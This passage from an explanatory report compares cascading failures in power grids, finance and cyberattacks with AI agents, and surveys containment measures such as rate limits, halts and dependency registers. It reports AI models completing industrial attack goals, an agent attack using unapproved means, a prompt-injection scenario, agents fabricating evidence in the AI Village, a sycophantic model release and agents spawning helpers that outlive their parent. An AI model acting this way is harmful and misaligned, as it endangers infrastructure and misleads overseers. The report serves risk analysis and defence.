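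Researchers also disagree about the cause of the heavy tail. One theory is self-organised criticality, in which growing demand and the repairs after each blackout keep the grid close to the point where failures multiply. In *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) propose a simpler explanation, that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city sizes do, and cutting off a very large city causes a very large blackout. In the United States, the two distributions have a similar α. In their simulations of the German grid under moderate load, nearly 98% of blackouts involved a single disconnection, whereas a branching cascade would grow through many small steps. The German grid was too small to reproduce the power law, so the support for their explanation comes mainly from theory and the American comparison.

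If Nesti and colleagues are right, strengthening the grid would make giant blackouts only modestly rarer, and it might be better to invest in batteries and local generators that help customers endure them. Customers of the companies hit by NotPetya likewise survived on their reserves. The size of a failure would also depend heavily on how many people rely on the part that fails, and researchers can measure that number for digital services.

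### Dependence on a few providers

Many websites rent the services that make them reachable. A domain-name provider translates a site's name into an address, and a content-delivery network keeps copies of its pages close to readers. Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020), in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, studied the 100,000 most popular websites and found that 89% depended on an outside provider of domain names, content delivery or security certificates, with no backup if it failed. Failures at the three largest providers of a given service could affect 50 to 70% of the sites. These figures are old, but *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) confirms that the web still relies heavily on a few providers, and that this finding holds whichever commercial VPN researchers use to measure it.

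MCP servers give AI agents their tools. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to reach 179 of them, drawn from two public directories, in June 2025. Of the 76 that responded, 65 (86%) were on Cloudflare's network. Economists measure concentration by squaring each provider's share and adding the results, which gives 1 for a monopoly. Sohail's result is 0.736, and American competition authorities regard anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated.

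The 86% figure reflects the sample as much as the market. Sohail took 150 of the 179 servers from the directory of one hosting company, Smithery, and all of those that responded ran on Smithery's own platform. Of the 20 that responded from the other directory, at least 9 were on Cloudflare's network. That is still a large share for one company, but 20 servers are too few for a reliable estimate.

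Concentration indicates how many customers one failure could reach. It doesn't measure how often providers fail, and a large provider may well be more reliable than the small ones it replaced. But concentration can weaken the protection that alternative suppliers gave some customers of firms hit by NotPetya. If a company's five suppliers all rent from the same cloud provider, one outage there could disrupt all five.

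### The missing record for agents

No comparable long record exists for agents. The blackout data show that building one would first require a duty to report every incident above a fixed size. Of the 856 events they examined, Hines, Apt and Talukdar excluded the 418 that fell below the reporting thresholds because companies had reported them so unevenly. Even the mandatory records often lacked the detail to show whether a blackout had cascaded, so reports on agents would have to state which failure caused which, and which model, tools and providers each agent used. They would also need a common measure of size, such as money lost or people affected.

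Calculating rates from these reports would also require a count of agents and their actions, which is missing, and a reliable way to tell agents apart. Over two weeks in August 2001, Moore, Shannon and Brown saw two million addresses spreading Code Red, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period, because many computers had changed address and were counted several times. Measuring the losses that spread through agents would require a record of which companies rely on which agents, like the database that made the NotPetya study possible.

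Such a record would take time to become useful. The standard error on α shrinks with the square root of the number of large events, so 100 events give an error of about 10%. The western grid took 22 years to produce that many. Agents change much faster than power grids, so by the time anyone had recorded 100 large incidents, the earliest might involve agents no longer in use.

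## Stress tests, exercises and expert forecasts

Planners have no long record of AI agent failures to learn from, so they have to study failures that have not happened. They can remove a part from a model of the infrastructure and calculate the effects, rehearse an emergency, or ask experts how likely a disaster is.

### Losing one component

Power engineers use the first method every day. Under the N−1 rule, which E.ON Netz neglected to check in 2006, a grid must be able to lose any one major component, such as a line, a transformer or a power station, without overloading the others. Starting from the current state of the grid, the operator's software simulates the loss of each component separately and recalculates the flow on every line and the voltage at every station. If any of these losses would break a limit, the operator reroutes current or changes which power stations run. After a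 real loss, the operator must prepare the grid to withstand another, usually within 30 minutes in North America.

The rule covers only single losses partly because the number of combinations grows so quickly. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single losses, about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. If each calculation takes a hundredth of a second, the single losses take less than two minutes, the pairs almost six days and the triples more than 50 years. Operators also test some pairs that are likely to fail together, such as two lines on the same towers, but they can only include pairs they have thought of.

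A grid can therefore pass the test and still black out when a storm removes several lines at once. The calculation also needs accurate data, including settings like the trip setting that E.ON Netz's staff overlooked. The 30 minutes help only if operators notice the first loss. Before the 2003 North American blackout, the alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed, and its operators did not realise they were losing lines.

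The result of a single-loss test also depends on what counts as a component. Microsoft's email service could survive the loss of any one server, but not the loss of its only gateway system. A company with ten agents could switch off each in turn, find that the other nine keep working, and still lose all ten when their shared model fails. A single-loss test for agents should therefore also remove models, cloud regions and login services.

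### Following unpaid debts

Economists do a similar calculation for firms that owe each other money. Eisenberg and Noe set out the standard method in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001). A firm that cannot pay everything it owes pays out all it has, divided among its creditors in proportion to their claims. Its total payment is

*p*ᵢ = min(*d*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ + Σⱼ πⱼᵢ*p*ⱼ)

where *d*ᵢ is what firm *i* owes, *e*ᵢ is the money it has from outside the network, and πⱼᵢ is the share of firm *j*'s payments that goes to firm *i*. Everyone's payment depends on everyone else's, so the calculation begins by assuming that all firms pay in full. It finds the firms that could not, works out what they can pay, and checks the others again. It stops when a round finds no new defaults, which takes at most as many rounds as there are firms.

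Suppose A owes B 100 but has only 60, while B owes C 80 and has 10 of its own. A pays B 60, which leaves B with 70 to pay C. If A had paid in full, B would have had 30 left after paying C, so B absorbs 30 of A's shortfall of 40 and passes the other 10 to C.

This calculation passes losses between firms but leaves out the costs of bankruptcy, which add to them. If legal fees and hurried sales used up a fifth of B's 70, C would receive 56 and be short by 24 instead of 10. A fault that hits several firms also uses up money that would have protected their creditors. If a bad update to a model that A and B both use cost each of them 10, A would pay 50, B would have nothing of its own to add, and C would be short by 30.

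The method also leaves out time. If A had plenty of money but a cyberattack stopped it from sending any today, B could pay only its own 10, and C would be short by 70 until A's systems recovered.

### A cyberattack on one large bank

Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee studied this kind of delay for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020). They used records of 2018 payments through Fedwire, the central bank's system for large transfers. In their scenario, one of the five most active American banks can receive payments for a day but cannot send any, and other banks do not notice and keep paying it. The researchers recalculated how much each bank would have held in reserve at the end of the day, and counted a bank as impaired if the amount was far below its usual level.

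On average, the attack impaired 38% of the network by assets, excluding the attacked bank. The share was higher on some days and in some regions. If banks responded to the uncertainty by holding back payments, the missing payments came to more than 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. The researchers also worked backwards from a bad outcome and found that trouble starting at banks with less than $10 billion in assets could be enough to impair a significant part of the system. Small banks could fail together if they share a technology supplier.

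In this study, an impaired bank is short of reserves for a day, which is much less serious than bankruptcy. The scenario also omits emergency lending by the central bank, and a real attack suggests that this omission matters. *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022) examines an attack lasting several days on a company that supplied technology to American banks. The company's customers had trouble sending payments, which left other banks short. Those banks used spare reserves or borrowed, the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open longer, and the problem did not spread from them to more banks. The 38% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many banks would need spare reserves or a loan, but not of how many would fail.

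### An insurer's scenario and a supervisor's exercise

In 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies published a scenario in which a cyberattack on a major payments system disrupts businesses around the world. They estimated the loss at $3.5 trillion of economic output over five years. This is a weighted average of three versions of the attack, with losses ranging from $2.2 trillion in the mildest to $16 trillion in the most extreme. An average of $3.5 trillion means that the most extreme version can have a weight of no more than about 9%.

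The $3.5 trillion is the estimated loss if the attack succeeds, and it depends heavily on how long the disruption lasts and what counts as a loss. An earlier Lloyd's study, *Cloud Down* (2018), estimated losses of $7 billion to $15 billion if one of the three largest cloud providers went offline in the United States for three to six days. It counted businesses' direct losses in one country, while the payments scenario counted losses in world economic output over five years. These differences in scope probably explain more of the gap than any difference in how dangerous the two failures are.

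Supervisors are usually more interested in whether a bank can recover. In 2024 the European Central Bank gave 109 banks a scenario in which every preventive measure had failed and an attack had badly damaged the databases behind their core systems. All of them had to describe how they would respond, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery test. The central bank concluded that the banks had suitable plans but still had work to do. It did not publish a figure for total losses. The scenario avoided arguments over whether an attacker could get in, which often take up time in such planning. However, the exercise tested only how each bank would recover, not how problems would spread between banks.

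### AI models against a model factory

The American consultancy Booz Allen tested whether leading AI models could attack an industrial network. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated network in a Virginia laboratory that stood in for a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, real industrial controllers and a robotic arm. The testers told the models which parts of the network to work on but gave them no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight attack goals, including taking control of the arm and moving it. They had to wait for human approval before doing anything with a physical effect.

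In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to go from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone. A single gateway had open connections to 14 industrial devices, so anyone who controlled it could reach all of them. Segmentation and other defences slowed the models, and one controller initially rejected a stop command, but the models often found another route.

Help Net Security reports that the models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own functions, as a skilled engineer might have done. The result is good evidence that attacks on industrial equipment have become faster and need fewer specialists. It is weaker evidence about how many real plants would be compromised, because that depends on how closely their passwords, connections and staff resemble the laboratory's. A plant without default passwords would be harder to attack, and real operators would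 try to stop the intrusion.

### Scenarios with agents and shared models

Financial authorities have begun to describe AI failures, but mostly without figures. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk. It also worried that trading models might learn that crises are profitable and act in ways that make crises more likely. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee urged the Bank and the financial regulator to run AI-specific stress tests. Nagaraj and Lee's formulas could structure such a test, but the testers would still have to assume how often a shared model fails and how much harm each failure does.

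*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, sorts the risks to physical infrastructure from advanced AI by five questions: what new capabilities attackers and defenders gain, how a compromise gets in, how it spreads between systems, who is in control when it spreads, and whether organisations can respond. It defines a cross-system cascade as a local AI failure or bad decision that spreads into other infrastructure through technical links, shared information, services or suppliers. Some of these routes, such as two utilities using the same model, would not appear on a map of pipes and cables.

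In the main example, a hypothetical electricity company uses an AI assistant to help staff diagnose faults. An attacker alters a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired operator with many alarms and little time accepts it. The action puts more stress on neighbouring systems, and other software reuses the false information. Recovery is slow because the electricity company and the assistant's supplier are unsure which of them is responsible.

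The scenario is believable because E.ON Netz's staff made a similar switching mistake in 2006 without any AI. An N−1 calculation on each recommended action would catch many such errors, provided it did not use the data the attacker had altered. Thapa and colleagues likewise think the best defences are seldom changes to the model alone. They recommend limiting what the assistant can do, mapping dependencies and having fallback procedures. They coded published work against 50 questions, which helps find gaps in a plan but cannot show how likely the scenario is.

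### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports probability estimates from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. It covered 24 kinds of risk from AI, including "multi-agent risks", which include conflict and collusion between agents, cascading failures and new security weaknesses. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risks.

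For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that organisations add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that they adopt practical, cost-effective ones.

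Even with these safeguards, the experts on average gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030. Only five risks stayed above 10%. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their average estimate was between about 5% and 10%. Without new safeguards, multi-agent risks also ranked outside the five most severe, a group that included dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

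The experts' comments suggest that a separate score for multi-agent risks may be misleading. One expert described them as more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own, so some of the harm that agents do together may be counted under cyberattacks. Another feared that society would come to depend on millions of interacting agents and be unable to switch them off to find a fault. The panel also disagreed about whether cloud and data companies should be responsible for such failures. More evidence would not settle that disagreement, because it is about who ought to be liable.

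The percentages warrant caution, and the ranking of the risks is probably more reliable. If the 24 risks were independent, a 5% chance of each would make at least one catastrophe by 2030 about 71% likely. They are not independent, and Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them, but few of the experts can have had such a high total in mind. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts. Subject specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

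The definition of a catastrophe also requires very large losses. The Microsoft outage, which Anderson Economic Group estimated at $7 billion, would be one level lower, under "severe", and a $50 billion failure would fall into a gap between the two levels. The study therefore provides little information about the chance of an outage several times worse than Microsoft's, which is the kind many companies most need to plan for.

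### A "digital pandemic"

*When digital systems fail*, a report from the UN's disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), covers failures that nobody intends. Practitioners from international organisations, governments, universities and companies wrote it. The report uses the term "digital pandemic" for a large, escalating failure of critical digital systems, and calls it a plausible scenario that current arrangements cannot manage. Its six priorities include mapping dependencies between sectors, treating unintentional disruption as a core risk, and cooperating on analogue fallbacks, which let essential services continue without computers.

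The November 2026 failures at Microsoft and the FAA support the emphasis on accidents, since both happened without an attacker. Fallbacks also proved useful when British surgeries returned to paper records. The word "pandemic" is less helpful because it suggests that failures spread from one system to another, whereas a natural disaster or a faulty update can affect many systems at once. Calling such a failure "plausible" justifies preparing for it but does not help a government decide how much to spend.

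### Amodei's botnet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines under common control). He thinks it could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The 6 to 12 months end between March and September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

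Amodei bases this worry partly on how much faster AI has been improving since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He also cites the Hugging Face attack, arguing that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for limits could have caused a catastrophe.

The attack shows that agents can pursue a goal by means their developer never approved. But breaking into one company for a weekend is much easier than keeping control of the internet. A botnet would have to break into very different kinds of systems, and to persist it would have to infect machines faster than their owners cleaned them. Sabin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that Amodei gave few details of how this would happen and that several security experts found the idea far-fetched.

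Their most concrete objection concerns computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its machines, while an AI swarm needs models and the hardware to run them. The supplier of a commercial model can cut the swarm off, and attackers who use an open model have to pay for computing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that the best models need huge data centres, so they could not simply copy themselves onto whatever machines they broke into.

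Attackers can partly get around this limit. They can run agents on stolen model keys, as Amazon found. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, suggests in Gulf News that agents could also rent hardware from a cloud company that did not know what it was hosting. Stolen keys and rented machines might support a large attack for a while, but it would be much harder to sustain one across the whole internet for months while suppliers looked for the unexplained usage.

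Losses of hundreds of billions of dollars would also far exceed those from any cyberattack so far. John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI writes in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that NotPetya, possibly the most expensive attack in history, did about $10 billion of damage, and that most very large attacks cost hundreds of millions. If losses from cyberattacks had the same heavy tail as American blackouts, with an α of about 1, an attack costing $200 billion would be a twentieth as likely as one costing $10 billion. This reasoning assumes that future attackers will resemble past ones, but Amodei argues that they will not.

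Agents would not need to control the entire internet to cause damage on that scale. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. CrowdStrike's faulty update had a global effect by accident. The forecast's claim about very costly damage is therefore easier to defend than its claim about taking over the internet.

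### Robert Lee's reply

Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos and is not the Rob T. Lee quoted above, thinks such scenarios distract from people who are already using AI to attack. In a November 2026 *Financial Times* article, summarised by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, he argues that attacking industrial equipment used to take rare expertise and months of planning, so many owners never protected it well. Now, he says, hackers can have a language model read the manuals. In Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a report on the same article, Lee agrees with Amodei that people will die, but expects the deaths to come from attacks on industrial systems by states and criminals.

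Lee bases his case on past attacks. Hackers linked to Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. In 2017, hackers linked to Russia attacked the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and might have caused a major accident if their malware had not unexpectedly shut the plant down. AI played no part in those attacks, but Lee expects attackers to feed what they learned into models and use it on a larger scale.

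Dragos has also investigated a case that did involve AI. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations, including a water utility serving the Monterrey area. The attacker used Claude and GPT models, and Claude identified a system connected with the water equipment as a valuable target. The attempt to reach that equipment failed. This case and the Booz Allen test support Lee's claim that AI saves attackers time and expertise, but they do not show that AI has yet helped anyone cause physical damage.

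Other figures fit a gradual change better than a sudden one. According to Antena 3, the security company Orange Cyberdefense counted about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 10,000, or 41% more than in 2025. Cases rose by an average of 36% a year over the previous five years, so AI has not obviously changed the trend. Some attackers in 2026 may have used AI tools, but Orange found no attack that an AI had led.

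Lee's claim about the present therefore has much better support than Amodei's claim about next year. Lee's prediction of deaths is less certain, because it extrapolates from a few serious attacks and gives no date or number. Both men run companies with a stake in the subject. Lee's company, Dragos, sells protection for industrial systems, and Amodei's, Anthropic, builds the models that he wants the industry to develop more slowly.

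The two positions are compatible, since one concerns what agents might soon be able to do and the other what people are doing with them now. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes an intermediate danger. His reasonable worst case, as Adevărul reports it, is an attack with an AI component that escapes its makers' control and spreads like a faster WannaCry or NotPetya. Hospitals would turn ambulances away and shops couldn't take payments. This requires neither a takeover of the internet nor agents with aims of their own. WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, spread far beyond their first victims without AI.

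## Containing failures across organisations and borders

Power grid operators, stock exchanges and software companies have long had to stop failures that spread faster than people can follow. The table lists their main methods alongside the closest equivalents for AI agents.

| Measure in other sectors | Nearest measure for agents | Status for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity and planned load shedding | Limits on actions per minute | In use on single platforms, with no shared order of priority |
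| Trading halts | Automatic pauses | In use inside companies; a proposal for halts across platforms |
| Staged software releases | Staged model updates | In use, at each developer's discretion |
| Diverse suppliers | A different model as backup | Available to deployers who pay for it |
| Supervision of critical technology providers | Registers of agents and their dependencies | In use inside some companies; public registers are early projects |

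### Spare capacity and load shedding

Grid operators in continental Europe together keep about 3,000 megawatts of fast reserve, roughly the output of the two largest power-station units. Customers pay for this reserve every day, though the grid rarely needs all of it. In November 2006 the western part of the grid lost three times that much power, and load shedding stopped the collapse.

Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Relays in substations measure the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 hertz and falls when demand exceeds supply. Under EU rules, the first relays disconnect customers at 49 hertz, and further steps cut off about half of all demand by 48 hertz. The relays work without receiving a message or identifying the cause of the shortage. Operators also pay some factories to accept disconnection. When the European grid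 split again in January 2021, operators cut about 1,700 megawatts of this kind of demand in France and Italy, and reconnected the grid in about an hour.

The relays that disconnect customers when frequency falls are crude. In August 2019 they cut off more than a million British customers, including Newcastle Airport. Power returned within 45 minutes, but some trains had shut themselves down when the frequency fell and could not restart without a technician. Load shedding is also the wrong remedy for excessive voltage, as the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal showed.

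Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how fast each agent acts, how often it calls tools and how much it consumes in total, though they concede that the thresholds are difficult to choose. Such limits would give people time to respond to an attack. A worm that could otherwise reach 75,000 agents in 16 minutes would need at least 16 hours if each agent could contact only one new agent an hour. The same limit would also delay legitimate work, such as an agent paying 200 suppliers at the end of the month.

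Load shedding works partly because grid operators decide in advance who loses power first. When a model provider runs short of capacity, however, a hospital's agent may wait behind a marketing agent unless the hospital has paid for priority. Grid operators can also all measure the same grid frequency, while companies have no comparable signal that agents elsewhere are failing.

### The five-second pause

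On 6 May 2010, US share prices crashed and largely recovered within minutes. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official findings. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Buyers withdrew, and by 2:45:28, orders to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had fallen to a quarter of their morning level.

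At that moment, software at the Chicago exchange paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, and first the futures and then SPY began to recover. The pause gave buyers time to return, which broke the loop in which falling prices drove them away. It worked even though the original cause, the fund manager's program, kept selling until 2:51.

The US securities regulator also dated the rebound to the pause in slides from that May (SEC, 2010). CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010) credits the pause with restoring balance to the whole stock market, although CME Group owns the exchange and had an interest in saying so. The timing is persuasive, but this is a single case, and nobody can test what would have happened without the pause.

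The pause covered only one product. FOW describes a second shortage of buyers that began at about the same time, and some individual shares sold for a cent. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

### Do halts cause the rush they are meant to stop?

The United States can also halt trading across the whole stock market, under a rule introduced after the crash of 1987. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13% and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% halt was triggered four times in ten days in March 2020, but the 13% and 20% halts have never been triggered.

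When investors know the price at which trading will halt, they can rush to sell before they are locked in, which pushes the price towards that threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived it from a model in which investors dislike holding shares they cannot sell. In E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, they found that prices swung more widely and trading increased as the market approached a halt, as the model predicts. Large falls also tend to be turbulent in markets without halts, which weakens this evidence.

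The clearest warning comes from China, which in January 2016 introduced a trading halt at a 5% fall in a market that often moved sharply. Trading stopped on two of the first four days, and the authorities abolished the rule. Kim, Suardi and Zhao found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that it failed to stabilise prices and delayed their adjustment to news.

Other studies find no rush to trade before a halt. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European markets and found that trading slowed as the interruptions approached. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' trade body, found that traders also held back before the American halts of March 2020, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic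 Them?* also found that those halts helped, although price swings grew immediately after trading resumed. Chen, by contrast, told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction that month and would probably have coped without the halts.

The disagreement probably arises partly because halts differ in length and in how tightly their thresholds are set. Traders have much more reason to sell before a long closure of the whole market than before a brief halt in one share. Chen recommends wider thresholds where prices normally vary more, and halts that respond to direct signs of disorder as well as to price.

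Halts can also interfere with other rules. On 24 August 2015, the prices of 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds moved enough to set off a pause (Gerig and Murphy, 2016, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*). Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports that one exchange's narrow limits on price changes then slowed the funds' recovery and may have caused further delays.

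AI developers already use automatic pauses on their own systems. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes monitors that call in a person when an agent crosses a threshold. For marketplaces that many companies' agents share, Reid and colleagues propose pauses in stages, first slowing the agents and then stopping them all. In one version, the operator keeps the triggers secret so that agents cannot exploit them. Secrecy should weaken any magnet effect, in which agents rush to act before a halt and so bring it on sooner. But honest deployers could not plan for a halt, and a patient attacker could find the trigger by trial and error. Reid and colleagues also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. This would loosen the coupling between agents at all times, without creating a threshold for them to rush towards.

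### Releasing updates in stages

A company that releases software in stages sends an update to a few machines, waits, and continues only if they keep working. After its 2024 failure, CrowdStrike adopted this method for the type of update that had caused it. If an update crashes every computer it reaches, a first stage covering 1% of computers limits the damage to that 1%. But if a defect affects one machine in 10,000, a first stage of 1,000 machines has only about a 10% chance of including an affected machine. Waiting can also be dangerous when the update fixes a security weakness, because attackers can compare the old and new versions, find the weakness and attack machines that don't have the update yet.

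Model developers can also release updates gradually, and many let deployers stay on an older version while they test the new one. In both cases, it is hard to know what to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. The version had done well in a small trial because participants liked it. A model that misread decimal commas would not crash anything, so the first stage of a gradual release would reveal the error only if somebody compared the payments with the invoices.

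### A different model as backup

The NotPetya study provides some of the best evidence for having diverse suppliers, since customers with several alternative suppliers had no measurable loss. Alternatives help less when they share weaknesses. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

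A backup model protects better against an outage than against a wrong answer. If one developer's servers fail, another's will probably still work, unless both rent from the same cloud provider. But two models may well make the same mistake, or one may accept the other's. Reid and colleagues describe an example from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When Claude Sonnet was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. These models are now old, but using different models gives little protection when they all trust the same file.

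Switching to a backup provider can overload it. Suppose one provider handles 60% of all agents' work and another handles 30% while running at 80% of its capacity. If the first fails, the second has room for only an eighth of the first provider's work. If the backup model is less resistant to prompt injection, the deployer's agents also become easier to hijack, so an attacker might cause the outage on purpose to force the switch. Deployers should test a backup model's resistance to attacks, as well as its ability to do the job, before they need it.

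### Supervising critical providers

A bank may not know that several of its suppliers rent from the same cloud company. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including important subcontractors. The EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use these registers to find providers whose failure could threaten the financial system. In November 2025 they published their first list, which has 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models.

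One of the three authorities leads the supervision of each provider. It can demand documents and inspect premises, and it can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal. It can also recommend changes but cannot force the provider to adopt them. As a last resort, national authorities can tell financial firms to stop using the provider, but a bank that runs its payments on one cloud could not leave quickly without causing the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

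The system is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents outages. Its most certain benefit is the register, which lets supervisors see shared dependencies that no single bank could find. Customers might treat supervision as an endorsement and move to the largest providers, which would increase concentration.

A bank that buys an agent would normally enter the supplier in its DORA register, and perhaps the model's developer as a subcontractor. The register would not show which other companies' agents rely on that agent's output. Public registers that might eventually show this are at an early stage. Reid and colleagues mention Project NANDA at MIT, which is building a registry where agents can find each other and collect reputation scores. They know of no widely trusted body that issues identities to agents across the internet. Without one, a register can give a badly misleading picture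 of how many people are behind the agents it lists. On the agent social network Moltbook, for example, researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people.

### Attackers, missing maps and essential services

Attackers, unlike storms, can adapt to the defences they face. If the furniture maker stops all payments after more than five changes of bank details in an hour, an attacker who makes four an hour can change 96 a day without triggering the halt. An attacker who only wants disruption can make six changes within an hour to stop every payment. A daily limit on changes would help against the first attacker, and a halt covering only the changed accounts would help against the second. Staged releases have a similar weakness. The malicious code that attackers hid in SolarWinds' network software in 2020 waited up to two weeks before acting, so an infected update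 could look healthy through a short first stage.

Nobody has a full map of which agents rely on each other, as grid operators have of the lines between their stations. Stopping one agent could therefore trigger a cascade, or fail to stop everything the agent had started. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can launch helpers that keep running after their parent stops. They recommend that a stop order pass down to every helper and that each helper also have a time limit. The time limit is more robust because it works even if nobody knows the helper exists. Spending limits and caps on new contacts have the same advantage, so they are good first measures while there is no full map.

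Stopping a system may also do more harm than the fault. A 15-minute halt in share trading postpones some deals, but people could die if an agent that dispatches ambulances stopped for that long. When the Federal Aviation Administration's telecommunications network became unstable on 13 November 2026, stopping departures was safe because aircraft already in the air could still land. Agents that run essential services also need a safe way to stop, such as finishing urgent tasks, refusing new ones and handing the rest to staff who still know how to do them. A deployer without such staff cannot safely stop its agents.

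### Three tiers of control

Most of these measures assume that somebody has the authority to use them. In an August 2026 report from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

| Tier | Who can act | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation | Stop, isolate or roll back any agent | Control agents that customers or suppliers connect |
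| Federated governance: several organisations share rules | Each organisation for its own agents; the marketplace or the parties' agreement for the shared system | Require common identities, logs, joint tests, pauses and cooling-off periods | Inspect another member's agents, unless the rules allow it |
| Open environments: no common authority exists | Each organisation for its own agents; volunteers for shared standards | Distrust strangers, limit exposure, sign and check tools | Halt or roll back the whole system |

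The furniture maker's own agents are in the first tier. If the timber merchant replaces its clerk with an agent, the furniture maker leaves that tier without changing anything itself, and may not notice.

In the second tier, companies need more than a shared message format. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the same record as 18 crates for 3 July because the two companies assume different units and date formats. Agreed definitions would prevent this. Cooling-off periods help with mistakes that get through, since a company cannot reverse a deal alone once another company has acted on it. Each company can also keep the other tier's limits on its own agents, whatever its partners do.

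The third tier has the largest gap. Market halts, ways to withdraw bad software from a registry, and emergency response teams already exist, but no standards body has brought the operators together to combine them. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a wide halt. An operator that removed a popular tool on suspicion might disable thousands of legitimate agents and face claims from their owners, so it would have a reason to wait for certainty while the failure spread.

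The tiers are useful because they separate measures a company can adopt immediately from those that need the consent of others, but they do not rank the measures by effectiveness. Reid and colleagues offer a selection of controls for deployers to consider, and many of those for open environments have never been tested in a large failure.

### Arrangements that already cross borders

Europe's grid operators have the most developed arrangements. EU rules require them to prepare defence and restoration plans and to help each other in an emergency. Two coordination centres, run by Amprion in Germany and Swissgrid in Switzerland, monitor the whole continental grid. The operators share one measurement, know their neighbours and have agreed on many of their actions in advance. Halting AI agents across organisations would need the same preparation, because the organisations would have no time to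 negotiate during a failure.

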